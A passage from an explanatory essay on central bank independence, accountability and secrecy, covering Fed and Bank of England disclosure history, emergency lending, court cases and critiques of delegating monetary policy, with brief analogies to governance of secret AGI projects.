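The fifth precept stops an emergency from permanently expanding an agency's power. Only the legislature, or elected ministers using powers it has given them, may extend what the agency can do. If an agency already has the legal power to do something that legislators never imagined, it should try to consult elected leaders before acting. Tucker thinks the ECB should have done so during the euro crisis.

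Four more rules cover agencies with several jobs. The jobs must be closely connected, each must meet the criteria on its own, and combining them must produce clearly better results. Each job needs its own objectives and constraints. Each also needs its own committee, most of whose members sit on no other committee, and the committees must keep one another informed. Tucker also asks officials to stay out of public arguments unrelated to their mandate.

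The Fed doesn't fully meet these standards. Its goals of high employment and stable prices are unranked, and Money and Banking notes that its goals for financial stability are even harder to monitor. The Fed also discussed its choice of inflation target privately with members of Congress, but Tucker thinks it should have consulted the public. He sees nothing in US constitutional law that would stop Congress from setting clearer objectives, but he doubts that it will. A vague mandate takes less time to write and lets legislators blame the agency later.

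Archer and Levin (2018), in *Robust Design Principles for Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that a law should be so specific. They would keep the statute fairly broad so that it can last for decades. The central bank would set out its targets and instruments in a separate document, which elected officials would have to approve or endorse and revisit every five years. Politicians would then have a say in the big choices but not in each decision. Tucker, by contrast, would want legislators to set the targets themselves. Both approaches give the public a standard for judging the bank.

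Archer and Levin use Venezuela to show that good legal design is not enough. In late 1992 its central bank received many of the protections on Tucker's list. Board members had staggered six-year terms, and the government could dismiss them only for grave misconduct. The bank controlled its own budget, could not lend directly to the government and had to publish reports explaining its decisions. But the country had just been through mass riots and repeated coup attempts, and the next government came to power promising populist policies.

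In January 1994 a major Venezuelan bank ran out of money. The central bank lent the deposit insurance agency about 4 percent of national output, on the understanding that the government would refinance the loans. By spring the government expected the central bank to bear the whole cost. The central bank's head and two other board members resigned, and more cooperative officials replaced them. The central bank's legal protections were less than two years old and had little public support. The episode fits Tucker's demand for wide public debate before delegation, although a banking crisis on that scale would have strained any central bank.

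### How a central bank answers for its decisions

Defenders of central bank independence want the legislature to hold the bank accountable for interest rates without controlling them. The bank would explain its decisions to legislators, who would be entitled to criticize them but would leave the rates alone. In practice, this accountability involves several steps, starting before an official takes office.

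The first is appointment. In the United States the Senate must confirm the Fed's governors, and reforms in 1977 and 1978 required it to confirm the chair and vice chair in those posts too, according to Archer and Levin. Before then, Nixon had been able to make Burns chair without a separate Senate vote. In Britain ministers choose most of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee can question their choices but cannot veto them, which seems to fall short of Tucker's dual key.

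The Fed and the Bank of England both publish how each member voted. The Bank of England releases its minutes with the decision, while the Fed releases its own three weeks later. Named votes make it harder for members to avoid personal responsibility for the committee's decisions, and they let the public see when the experts disagree.

Votes reveal less when all committee members share the same assumptions. On September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the FOMC left interest rates unchanged and issued a fairly calm statement. Archer and Levin treat this meeting as an example of groupthink. They propose holding members individually accountable to elected officials and the public, and having outsiders review the committee's strategy from time to time.

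The next condition is reports and hearings, such as the Fed chair's twice-yearly testimony to Congress. The Bank of England publishes a report with new forecasts every quarter, and the Treasury Committee regularly questions the governor and other policymakers about their decisions. Published forecasts are useful because anyone can later check how wrong they were.

In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must also write an open letter to the Chancellor if inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below the 2 percent target. The letter has to explain why inflation has moved so far from the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long the return will take. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor writes again. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 percent.

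The letters carry no penalty. Inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, and Andrew Bailey, who wrote the letters in that period, was still governor in 2026. But the rule prevents the Bank from choosing when to explain itself. It also counts inflation that is too low as a failure, so the Bank can't escape criticism by slowing the economy too much.

### When politicians may overrule the bank

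If explanations are not enough, some governments can take control for a time. Majone thought that overruling an agency should be "neither too easy nor too difficult", because easy overrides would destroy the agency's credibility and nearly impossible ones could deprive it of legitimacy. Tucker requires that any such power be explicit in law, and that politicians who use it tell the legislature and the public.

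British and Canadian law both come close to this. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. It must consult the governor first and put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and it can last no more than three months. In Canada, the finance minister can give the governor a written directive after consulting the governor and getting cabinet approval. The directive must be specific and cover a fixed period, and the government must publish it. Ministers in both countries have long left these powers unused.

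A minister's power to issue a public directive can protect a central bank as well as threaten it. A minister who has this power and chooses not to use it has accepted some responsibility for the bank's policy. The power also makes private pressure of the kind Nixon put on Burns harder to justify, since the minister has a lawful way to insist. Archer and Levin similarly argue that politicians who have no orderly way to take part in strategic choices may resort to informal pressure or disruptive changes in the law.

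Majone's best example comes from German competition policy. When the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it anyway. The minister must first get the opinion of another independent body, the Monopolies Commission, and everyone can see who made the final decision. One minister approved a merger between Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB over the office's objection, but ministers have rarely overruled the office.

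Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had no such procedure, but an ordinary majority in parliament could change the law that guaranteed its independence. Its authority also covered only monetary policy. In 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl pushed through monetary union with East Germany despite loud opposition from the Bundesbank's president, Karl-Otto Pöhl. The Bundesbank was still free to respond with high interest rates, and it did so.

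The ECB, whose status rests on treaties, is at the other extreme. Majone already thought in 1998 that it should have been more accountable. In 2005 he still considered the problem manageable, since people could check published inflation figures against the ECB's one main objective. The euro crisis made him much more pessimistic. His *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* describes how the ECB, the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund set detailed conditions for countries that needed rescue loans. In 2011 a committee of the German parliament received Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament had seen them.

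Majone warned in the 1990s that doubts about unelected bodies grow in proportion to their role. The ECB's clear mandate for price stability gave it little authority to help decide how Ireland should tax and spend.

### "All we can do is ask simple questions"

On June 28, 2011, Mervyn King and Tucker appeared before the Treasury Committee. George Mudie, its senior Labour member, complained that the committee's members could only put simple questions to King and listen to his "very erudite explanations". He asked what good such accountability was to elected politicians and whether the hearings could influence monetary policy.

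They replied, as Tucker recalls, that monthly decisions belonged to the Bank as long as Parliament kept it independent, but that Parliament could change or abolish the system. Tucker separates two kinds of responsibility. The Bank answers to Parliament for how well it carries out its mandate, and members of Parliament answer to voters for giving the Bank that mandate and keeping it in place. Mudie wanted influence over how the Bank carried out its mandate, but Tucker was telling him that his real power lay in Parliament's control of the mandate itself.

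This answer is reasonable, because the commitment to low inflation would have little credibility if a committee hearing could move interest rates. Simple questions are also good enough when the goal is simple. A member who knows nothing about economic models can ask why inflation is 5 percent when the target is 2. The inflation figure comes from a separate statistics office, and economists outside the Bank can explain whether the governor's excuse is sound. Tucker applies the same test to the law itself. He expects legislators could explain to a voter why low inflation is useful, but doubts they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, which most formulas for setting interest rates depend on.

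The defence that a central bank can always be abolished is weaker where the system is hard to change, as in the United States and especially the euro area. Abolition is legally possible there but not much of a threat. Even in Britain, where change is easier, abolition is a drastic response to a string of mediocre decisions.

It is weaker still where legislators can't see the results. Bank supervisors have long insisted that they cannot publish what they know about individual banks' health, so a committee may be unable to judge their work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values. His objection would also apply to an AGI project with classified results. For banks, he proposes a standard of resilience for the whole system, which politicians would set or approve and outsiders could check.

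## How much does a central bank keep secret?

A central bank's objectives, interest rate decisions and results are public. For a time, it keeps secret what officials said to one another before deciding and, in a crisis, which banks it lent to. The Fed once hid much more, including its interest rate decisions, but gave up much of this secrecy under outside pressure. Anyone who cites central banks as a precedent for a secret AGI project therefore has to specify which kind of secrecy they mean and how long it would last.

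### A law student asks for the Fed's instructions

In March 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, asked the Fed for the records of its January and February policy decisions. At the time, the FOMC met about once a month and wrote a "domestic policy directive" telling an official at the New York Fed whether to loosen or tighten policy and setting a range for the federal funds rate. The official carried it out by buying government securities from, or selling them to, about 25 firms. The FOMC published each directive only after a newer one had replaced it.

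The Freedom of Information Act opens government records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. The Fed refused Merrill's request under the act, then released the records on appeal because the waiting period had run out. Merrill sued anyway, to end the waiting period itself. The Federal Open Market Committee gave two reasons for the delay. If traders knew its plans, they would all buy or sell at once, and interest rates might jump further than the committee wanted. Large investors could also analyze and act on a directive faster than small ones.

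Two lower courts ruled for Merrill without deciding whether these harms were real. In *FOMC v. Merrill* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the FOMC's broadest argument, that an agency may delay the release of any internal document if immediate release would make its policy less effective. The justices thought this would leave little of the law's requirement of prompt disclosure. But they held that the government can keep some commercial information confidential for a short time, much as a company can while it negotiates a contract. The Fed could delay releasing a directive if it contained sensitive information and immediate release would significantly harm monetary policy or the government's commercial interests.

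The justices sent the case back to the district court to find out whether that was so. In 1981 the district court ruled for the FOMC, according to court papers that the Federal Reserve cleared for release in 2022.

The Department of Justice has described this privilege as giving only short-term protection. *Merrill* is therefore a precedent for hiding a plan for about a month, while it is being carried out, but not afterwards. The FOMC's second reason also looks weak, because large investors could afford to pay specialists to guess the directive from the Fed's trades, so secrecy also gave them an advantage over small investors.

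### The same-day announcement

The month's wait that Merrill objected to was short by the Fed's earlier standards. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, the public had to wait for the Fed's annual report to read the official account of a decision until 1967, when the FOMC cut the delay to 90 days. The FOMC then cut it to 45 days in 1975 and to about 30 days in 1976.

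On February 4, 1994, the FOMC for the first time announced a decision on the day it was made. The committee raised its key interest rate for the first time in five years, and the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 2.4 percent that day (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). The fall resembles the sudden market reaction that the Fed had warned about in court. But investors had not expected a rate rise, and they would probably have worked it out from the Fed's trading within days. The committee kept announcing its decisions, and since May 1999 it has issued a statement after every meeting, whether or not it changed the rate.

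The FOMC now releases its records on this schedule:

| Record | When the public can see it |
| --- | --- |
| Decision, named votes and a short explanation of any dissent | Same day |
| Chair's press conference | Same day |
| Participants' economic forecasts, without names | Same day, four times a year |
| Minutes | After three weeks |
| Transcripts, staff forecasts and the policy options that staff drew up | After about five years |
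| Names of the people who made each forecast | After five years |
| Confidential information from or about foreign officials and businesses | The Fed may delete it from the transcripts |

The Fed releases transcripts a calendar year at a time, so the public waits up to six years for many of them, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*. Other central banks wait longer. As of 2017, the delay was eight years at the Bank of England, ten at the Bank of Japan and 20 at the ECB, according to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*

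Federal law sets very little of the Fed's disclosure schedule. It requires the Fed to keep a record of its policy actions and votes and to report on them to Congress each year, but press conferences, same-day statements and the three-week deadline for minutes are the Fed's own practice. Kevin Warsh has used this freedom since he became chair in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the FOMC's June statement had 132 words, down from 341 in April. The statement also left out "forward guidance", meaning hints about future interest rates.

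Chairman Warsh declined to submit his own forecast and put press conferences, minutes and transcripts under review, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). Mervyn King, the former governor of the Bank of England, is one of the review's leaders, according to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026). The minutes of the October meeting still came out after the usual three weeks. Kitco News' *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee* (2026) reported that Warsh had by then committed to press conferences only through the end of 2026.

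Warsh argues that market prices are the Fed's best source of information, and that the Fed loses that information when prices merely reflect its own hints. This is a reason to say less about future decisions, but not to withhold minutes or transcripts, which explain past decisions.

The FOMC will also vote on interest rates less often, with seven votes in 2027 and six in 2028 instead of the usual eight. William English, a former Fed official, told the *New York Times* that explanation matters more when votes are further apart, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026).

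### The transcripts that members didn't know about

The Fed wrote detailed memoranda of each FOMC discussion until May 1976 and published them about five years later. It stopped writing them the same year the district court first ruled for Merrill. Staff kept taping the meetings to help them write the minutes, but committee members believed that the tapes were erased and that no detailed record survived.

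In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Fed chair Alan Greenspan discovered and revealed that staff had typed up the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then all future ones after a five-year delay. Greenspan had argued against this kind of disclosure, telling the House Banking Committee that Fed policymakers needed to test ideas they had not fully thought through. He feared that if the public could read these, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

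The discovery let researchers test this fear, because they could now read what members had said when they thought nobody outside would ever see it. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared those meetings with later ones. They measured features of each member's remarks, such as the use of numbers, and used a computer model that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. After 1993 the same people interacted less, stuck more closely to scripts and used more numbers.

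The economy also changed during those years, which could have changed what members talked about. So the researchers compared newcomers with experienced members. In theory, newcomers care more about how they look to outsiders, who know little about them yet, so the prospect of publication should affect them more. If experienced members used 10 percent more numbers after 1993 and newcomers used 25 percent more, the researchers would attribute the extra 15 percentage points to newcomers' concern for their reputation, because economic news reaches both groups.

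The researchers were looking for two opposing effects. Publication might make members prepare better, which economists call discipline. It might also make them afraid to stand out, which they call conformity. The transcripts showed signs of both, in different parts of the meeting:

- In the first part, members describe the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. Newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had done more homework.
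- In the second part, members debate what to do about interest rates. Here newcomers interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less language of disagreement.

To compare the effects of discipline and conformity, Hansen and colleagues adapted the method Google developed to rank web pages. A member scored as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, went on to discuss the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

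This is decent evidence that Greenspan was too pessimistic, but the study only measured how members talked, not whether interest rate decisions got better. Colleagues may take up a topic for reasons other than learning something. The study is also better evidence about permanent secrecy than about the length of the delay. Members before 1993 expected their words to stay private forever, and they seem to have prepared less than those who expected publication in five years.

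Some of the disagreement may have moved to conversations that transcripts don't record. Calomiris (2020) reports that Fed governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 after 1993. He thinks members settled embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The timing doesn't prove that publishing transcripts caused the drop, since a respected chair and low inflation also gave governors fewer reasons to dissent.

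### Britain's hidden loans of 2008

The secrecy around crisis lending goes further. On October 1, 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, the Bank of England began lending secretly to HBOS, a large mortgage lender. Six days later it also began lending to Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). RBS's borrowing peaked at £36.6 billion and HBOS's at £25.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Revealed*. The peaks fell on different days, and the banks' combined borrowing peaked at £61.6 billion on October 17. Mervyn King, then the governor, later called the money a "bridge" to the government's public rescue of the banks, The Herald reported.

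Both banks had fully repaid their loans by January 16, 2009. The loans earned the government about £175 million, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. The Bank did not disclose the loans until November 24, 2009, when it wrote to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. It had kept them secret for almost 14 months, including ten months after the last repayment.

The Treasury knew about the lending at the time. The National Audit Office (2009), which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the Treasury had given the Bank an £18 billion indemnity against losses on part of the lending. An elected government had therefore taken on some of the risk and could have objected, but Parliament and the public had no chance to do so.

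When Lloyds TSB's shareholders approved its purchase of HBOS in November 2008, they too had not been told that HBOS was relying on emergency loans. Some of them sued. In 2019 a High Court judge held in *Sharp v Blank* that Lloyds should have told shareholders that the support existed, but he dismissed their claim for compensation.

The Bank kept its emergency support secret because news of such support can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. This had happened recently, in September 2007, when the BBC reported that another lender, Northern Rock, had asked the Bank for emergency help, and worried customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. HousingWire reported that the Bank said it would usually disclose such support once conditions had improved enough to make disclosure safe. The risk of panic justifies secrecy while a bank is in danger, but the Bank decided for itself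 when the danger had passed.

Paul Tucker, by then a deputy governor, defended the loans to the committee. "This was a dire situation," he said, according to Central Banking's *Bank bailed out two British lenders in secret*. His later objection to "trust us" regimes doesn't necessarily conflict with that defense, because Parliament could eventually check what the Bank had done.

A formal review did not begin until May 2012, when the Bank's governing board, the Court, asked Ian Plenderleith, a former executive director of the Bank, to examine the loans. Plenderleith (2012), in *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, looked for lessons for future lending to individual banks. He concluded that the loans had served their purpose and recommended better preparation for the next crisis. The findings are plausible, since the banks survived and repaid the money,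 but the Bank had chosen one of its own former officials to judge it, and the review came four years after the loans.

### Bloomberg sues the Fed

The Fed's secrecy about its crisis loans was narrower. It published its balance sheet every week, so anyone could see roughly how much it was lending, but it did not name the borrowers. In April and May 2008 the news organization Bloomberg used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the borrowers' names and the details of each loan made in those two months. The Fed refused, and Bloomberg sued.

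The Fed argued that disclosure would reveal which banks had been in trouble, and that banks afraid of exposure would not borrow in the next crisis, even if they needed to. In March 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ordered it to release its lending records (JURIST, *Second Circuit orders Federal Reserve to release lending data to media*, 2010). Without calling the Fed's fears groundless, the court held that the law contained no exemption for them and that the Fed should ask Congress if it wanted one.

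The Clearing House Association, a group of large banks, appealed to the Supreme Court. The Fed did not join the appeal, and its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (Katyal, West and colleagues, 2010) asked the justices not to take the case. The Court declined the case in March 2011, and the Fed released the records that month, almost three years after the loans.

By then Congress had set its own deadlines in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main US banking reform after the crisis. The Act made the Fed publish details of its crisis lending by December 1, 2010, and the Fed released data on more than 21,000 transactions. For later loans, the Fed must publish the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral the borrower pledged. It must do so within a year of closing an emergency lending program. For ordinary loans to banks that need cash, made through the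 Fed's "discount window", the delay is about two years.

Congress learns of emergency lending sooner, because the Fed must report it to two congressional committees within seven days of authorizing it. If the Fed chair asks for confidentiality, only the committees' chairs and senior opposition members may see the details. Dodd-Frank also bars the Fed from using its emergency powers to rescue a single failing company, so it could not use them to make a loan like the Bank of England's to HBOS.

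In Dodd-Frank, Congress accepted part of the Fed's argument, since a bank can still borrow without its customers finding out that week. The important difference from the British case is that Congress fixed the disclosure date in advance. A Fed official who approves a loan knows when outsiders will be able to examine it, and can't delay disclosure if the loan turns out to be embarrassing.

### What Congress's auditors may not examine

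Outside accountants audit the Fed's financial statements every year, but Congress has limited what its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), may examine. A 1978 law let the GAO audit the Fed, with four exceptions. It may not audit:

1. the Fed's dealings with foreign governments and central banks,
2. its deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy,
3. transactions it makes under the FOMC's direction, or
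4. internal discussions about any of these.

Dodd-Frank narrowed the exceptions to the GAO's power to audit the Fed. The GAO may now check whether the Fed kept proper accounts of its lending and securities trading, whether it took enough collateral, and whether it unfairly favored particular firms. The Act also ordered a one-time audit of the Fed's crisis lending, which led the GAO in 2011 to recommend stronger rules on matters such as conflicts of interest. But the GAO still may not judge whether the FOMC set the right interest rate.

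Some members of Congress have tried for years to remove the remaining limits. A bill to do so won 53 votes in the Senate in January 2016, short of the 60 it needed to move forward. Supporters say that Congress can't oversee the Fed if the GAO, Congress's own auditor, may not review the Fed's decisions. Fed officials reply that the GAO works largely at the request of members of Congress, who could order a review after every unpopular rate rise. The threat of a review might then influence the Fed's next vote on rates.

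The Fed's reply is fairly strong for interest rates, because outsiders can already judge those decisions from the votes and the inflation figures. But to judge an emergency loan, outsiders need the loan records or an auditor who has seen them, because inflation figures don't show whether the Fed charged a bank too little or took poor collateral.

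## Are central bank decisions technical or political?

In 2016, while senators were trying to let Congress's auditors review interest rate decisions, the former Fed chair Ben Bernanke wrote that Congress was not well suited to make such decisions because they were "technical and time-sensitive". Annelise Riles's *Financial Citizenship* (2018), a book about the culture of central banking, quotes this as an influential defense of the Fed. The defenders' account of legitimacy depends on this claim being roughly true, because in that account legislators make the political choices when they write the mandate, and central bankers work out how to carry it out.

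### Who decides what "stable prices" means

Van 't Klooster thinks the defenders' account describes only a small part of central bankers' job. He counts four steps between a mandate and a trade in financial markets, and argues that they make important choices at each step. The table applies his steps to the Fed.

| Step | Example | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (The mandate itself) | "Maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" | Congress |
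| Objectives | Inflation of 2 percent, with no fixed number for employment | FOMC |
| Strategy | Whether to make up for past years of low inflation | FOMC |
| Setting policy | An interest rate between 3.75 and 4 percent | FOMC |
| Implementation | Which securities to trade | Fed officials and trading staff |

The defenders' account best fits the regular votes on interest rates, because the committee mostly takes its goals as given when it votes. It fits the choice of those goals much less well.

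The FOMC published its 2 percent inflation goal on January 25, 2012. The Federal Reserve (2012) explained that monetary policy largely determines inflation in the long run, so the committee could set a numerical goal for it, and that 2 percent was "most consistent" with the mandate from Congress. The committee set no such goal for employment, which depends mostly on things it doesn't control. Its members' estimates of the normal unemployment rate were mostly between 5.2 and 6.0 percent. The US labor force was about 155 million people, so the experts' estimates of full employment differed by more than a million jobs.

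Bernanke (2012) told reporters in *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* that the Fed's statement of a 2 percent inflation goal made policy more transparent but did not change how the Fed conducted it. That's partly fair. Publishing a number even limits the committee's freedom somewhat, since anyone can compare it with the inflation figures. But "stable prices" could also mean prices that don't rise at all, while 2 percent inflation doubles them in 35 years, and Congress never voted on which it wanted.

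The FOMC has also changed what the target means. In 2020 it promised to let inflation run above 2 percent for a while to make up for years below it. Inflation then rose to its highest rate in four decades, though it was also high in countries whose central banks had made no such promise. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the Fed's scheduled review in 2025 revised the wording of its strategy without seriously re-examining how it sets policy.

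In June 2026 Kevin Warsh announced a task force on the Fed's approach to inflation. The economists Greg Mankiw, Thomas Sargent and William White lead it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Inflation Frameworks* (2026). Money and Banking's *Rethinking the Fed's Inflation Framework* calls the task force part of the broadest reconsideration of US monetary policy since 2012. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* says Warsh is keeping the 2 percent target "for now". Congress could step in at any time, but the Fed doesn't need its approval to adopt a new framework.

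The best reply is that all delegation leaves some discretion. Van 't Klooster accepts this, and gives several reasons for letting unelected officials make some political choices. New problems come up that no law foresaw, and legislators lack the time to deal with each one. Officials with more time and expertise may also decide better, and a clear mandate makes the promise of low inflation more credible. He considers it decisive that a legislature is entitled to choose how much discretion to give experts, since that is itself a political question. He also thinks the critics are selective, because private bankers are unelected too, and their decisions about who gets a loan can change a person's life.

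The political theorist Leah Downey makes the opposite case in her book *Our Money*, arguing that people keep democratic control of policy only if their legislature regularly uses its power over money. Van 't Klooster notes that delegation gives legislators more time to scrutinize the budget, but if Downey is right, a legislature that does not use its power over money for decades may no longer know how to use it. Congress gave the Fed its present goals in 1977 and has not revised them since. Archer and Levin's proposal that elected officials endorse the central bank's targets every five years would partly address Downey's concern without giving politicians a vote on interest rates.

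### Who gains from low interest rates?

Central bankers make a serious argument that monetary policy is neutral in the long run, because any boost to jobs and output fades once people expect higher inflation. On this view, the central bank only has to estimate how much of each the economy can sustain and aim for that, which sounds like a technical job.

Van 't Klooster objects that how a central bank fights inflation, and when it lets the economy go into recession, can also affect employment and wages for a long time. People who lose their jobs in a recession are hurt much more than people who own bonds.

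This dispute sharpened after 2008, when central banks turned to quantitative easing (QE), creating new reserves to buy large quantities of bonds and so lower long-term interest rates. Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, explains that QE also raises the prices of other financial assets, so their owners feel richer and spend more. The Bank of England bought £895 billion of bonds, equivalent at the program's height to about 40 percent of Britain's annual output.

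Van ’t Klooster cites an estimate that QE made the wealthiest tenth of British households £350,000 richer on average, and the poorest tenth £3,000 richer. The figures come from a 2018 Bank of England paper by Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates, and also include the effect of the Bank's interest rate cuts. But the paper concludes that the effect on standard measures of inequality was small, because the gains were broadly similar in proportion to what households already had.

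Both descriptions can be true. If a household with £10,000 and a household with £1 million each become 10 percent richer, the second still has 100 times as much as the first, but the gap has grown by £99,000. Someone saving for a first home will probably care more about the gap.

QE also affects more than wealth. Without it the recession might have been deeper, and poorer households might have lost more in wages than QE added to their wealth. Van 't Klooster himself thinks QE's effect on wealth has had too much attention compared with its effects on jobs, pay and investment.

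Dietsch (2020), in *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks*, argues that unintended effects on inequality and the environment threaten central banks' legitimacy. Defenders of central banks usually reply that elected governments can offset the effects on inequality. A government that dislikes how QE affects the distribution of wealth can tax capital gains or property, and taxes are more precise than any tool a central bank has. The same reasoning could allow a central bank to meet Tucker's criteria, which rule out big distributional choices but not every distributional effect. Bailey accepted in September 2026 that interest rates affect borrowers and savers differently, but argued that the aim is not to favor either group and that every household and business relies on the value of money.

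The reply works only if governments offset the effects. Central bankers have said they had to use quantitative easing because governments weren't doing enough with taxes and spending, while politicians have blamed central banks for the results. Each side can blame the other for how it used its powers, so voters can't easily tell whom to hold responsible.

### "A community apart"

Riles argues that central banks' claim to legitimacy depends on central bankers being "a community apart". The public gives up control in exchange for rule by experts, and expects those experts to keep their distance from politicians. But no central banker can do the job without dealing with ministries and legislators. During the 2008 crisis, Fed and Treasury officials coordinated closely and were careful to present a united front. Riles considers this coordination highly effective, but it also destroyed the Fed's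 image as separate from the government.

She objects mainly to the image of central bankers as apolitical. If central bankers tell the public they have nothing to do with politics, people will feel betrayed when they find out otherwise, even if the officials did nothing wrong. Politicians can then attack the Fed for doing things it has to do. This is a good reason to describe the job more honestly, but we can't infer from it how much independence central bankers should have.

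Central banks' ties to the financial sector are harder to defend. Senator Bernie Sanders complained in December 2015 that bankers had "hijacked" the Fed, which regulates them. Lawrence Summers rejected Sanders's remedies but agreed that the Fed was too close to the financial sector. During the 2008 crisis, the chairman of the New York Fed's board, who was there to represent the public interest, also sat on the board of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Summers called this "indefensible". He also noted that regulators need people who understand banks, but that those people may have learned to see things as bankers do.

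Some evidence suggests that central bankers' careers affect their decisions. Van 't Klooster cites Christopher Adolph's study of twenty central banks between 1950 and 2000, which found that 95 percent of central bankers were men and 47 percent had spent their whole careers in finance or government. Those with a background in finance preferred higher interest rates, which protect the value of loans but can increase unemployment. A government that followed Rogoff's advice and looked for someone who minds inflation more than the public does might well choose a banker, so this preference doesn't necessarily mean that private banks have captured the central bank. But the government's choice of expert would then be political. Van 't Klooster thinks central banks would consider more interests if they recruited more widely.

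Van 't Klooster lists six unsettled issues. He notes that central banks' own researchers write most of the literature and are very reluctant to challenge independence.

1. **How independent are central banks in practice?** The Fed announced that it would join an international network of central banks on climate change a few days after Joe Biden won the 2020 election. It left in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office.
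2. **Does accountability work?** Milton Friedman read all the Fed's annual reports from 1913 to the early 1960s. In good years the Fed described monetary policy as very powerful, and in bad years as one tool among many.
3. **What does taking money out of politics do to democracy?** Some political scientists think that voters lose interest and the far right benefits. It's hard to test this without more countries where governments still control monetary policy.
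4. **Does insulation improve decisions?** Central banks still need public support, and they may have chosen QE partly because it looked like a continuation of what they already did.
5. **How do central bankers' careers and technical vocabulary shape their debates?**
6. **How closely can a central bank coordinate with elected politicians and still be independent?**

Japan offers a little evidence on the third issue. Riles writes that Shinzo Abe campaigned in 2012 on a promise to make the Bank of Japan try unconventional policies. His party won that election and several more by landslides, although the bank did not reach 2 percent inflation within two years, as it had aimed to. So voters can take an interest in monetary policy, as the critics hope. But they rewarded the politician who took control of monetary policy before the new policies had worked, which is roughly what defenders of independence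 fear.

### When the job grows

From about 1990 to 2007, the standard model of central banking was one agency with one main objective, price stability, and one main instrument, the short-term interest rate. Lastra describes how the financial crisis, the pandemic and climate change have since expanded central banks' work and brought them closer to politics.

Climate policy shows how a technical rule can contain a political choice. When central banks buy company bonds, they try not to favor any industry, for instance by buying a cross-section of the market. But financial markets give carbon-intensive companies generous access to capital, so a central bank that copies the market helps them too. If it buys greener bonds instead, it is picking winners, as Adam Posen and the legal scholar Christina Skinner warned a House of Lords inquiry into QE. Neither policy is neutral, and the bank can't choose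 between them on the basis of price stability alone.

The best-known court case about an expanding remit concerned the ECB's purchases of government bonds. The ECB started the program in March 2015 to bring inflation up to just under 2 percent, and by November 2019 it and the euro area's national central banks had bought almost €2.1 trillion of bonds. Several Germans filed constitutional complaints against it. In December 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the program was within the ECB's mandate, but on May 5, 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to accept that ruling.

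The ECB had stated that inflation was below its target and that no milder measure would work. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the ECB had neither forecast the program's wider economic effects nor explained why the benefits justified them. The judges said these effects included losses for savers, cheaper borrowing for governments, and the survival of companies that were no longer viable. They gave the ECB three months to show that it had weighed such effects. If it did not, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. They did not find that the ECB had broken the ban on financing governments.

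Three days later the EU court restated that it alone may declare that an EU institution has broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The ECB supplied documents about its reasoning, the German parliament accepted them that July, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. The German ruling therefore changed little about the policy, and its legal basis is still disputed. But the German judges had made a fair request. They left the decision to the ECB and asked it only to explain why a program that affected almost everyone in the euro area was worth its side effects.

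In 1929 a US federal appeals court wrote that it would be "almost grotesque" for judges to correct the Fed's interest rates, since the market might change before they had ruled. Lastra reports that US courts have not reviewed monetary policy decisions since, although they do review bank supervision.

### Would a narrower mandate help?

The economist John Cochrane thinks the Fed has strayed into politics and should retreat. In Chicago Booth's *Does the US Need an Independent Fed?*, an essay based on a talk he gave in October 2025, he gives three examples:

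- QE is partly fiscal policy. When the Fed buys a ten-year bond with reserves that pay overnight interest, the government as a whole has replaced long-term debt with overnight debt. If interest rates then rise, taxpayers bear the cost.
- Buying mortgage bonds directs credit toward housing and away from other uses.
- Bailouts move money from taxpayers to financial firms that borrowed too much.

Cochrane would give the Fed a narrower mandate, fewer tools and stricter accountability. Like Rogoff, he doubts that independence achieves much if central bankers share the government's preferences. He would let the Fed intervene in a crisis only after Congress had explicitly suspended the rules. Tucker also wants elected politicians, not the agency, to decide whether to extend its powers in an emergency. Warsh also promised at his confirmation hearing to focus more narrowly on prices and employment,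 according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh’s task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026).

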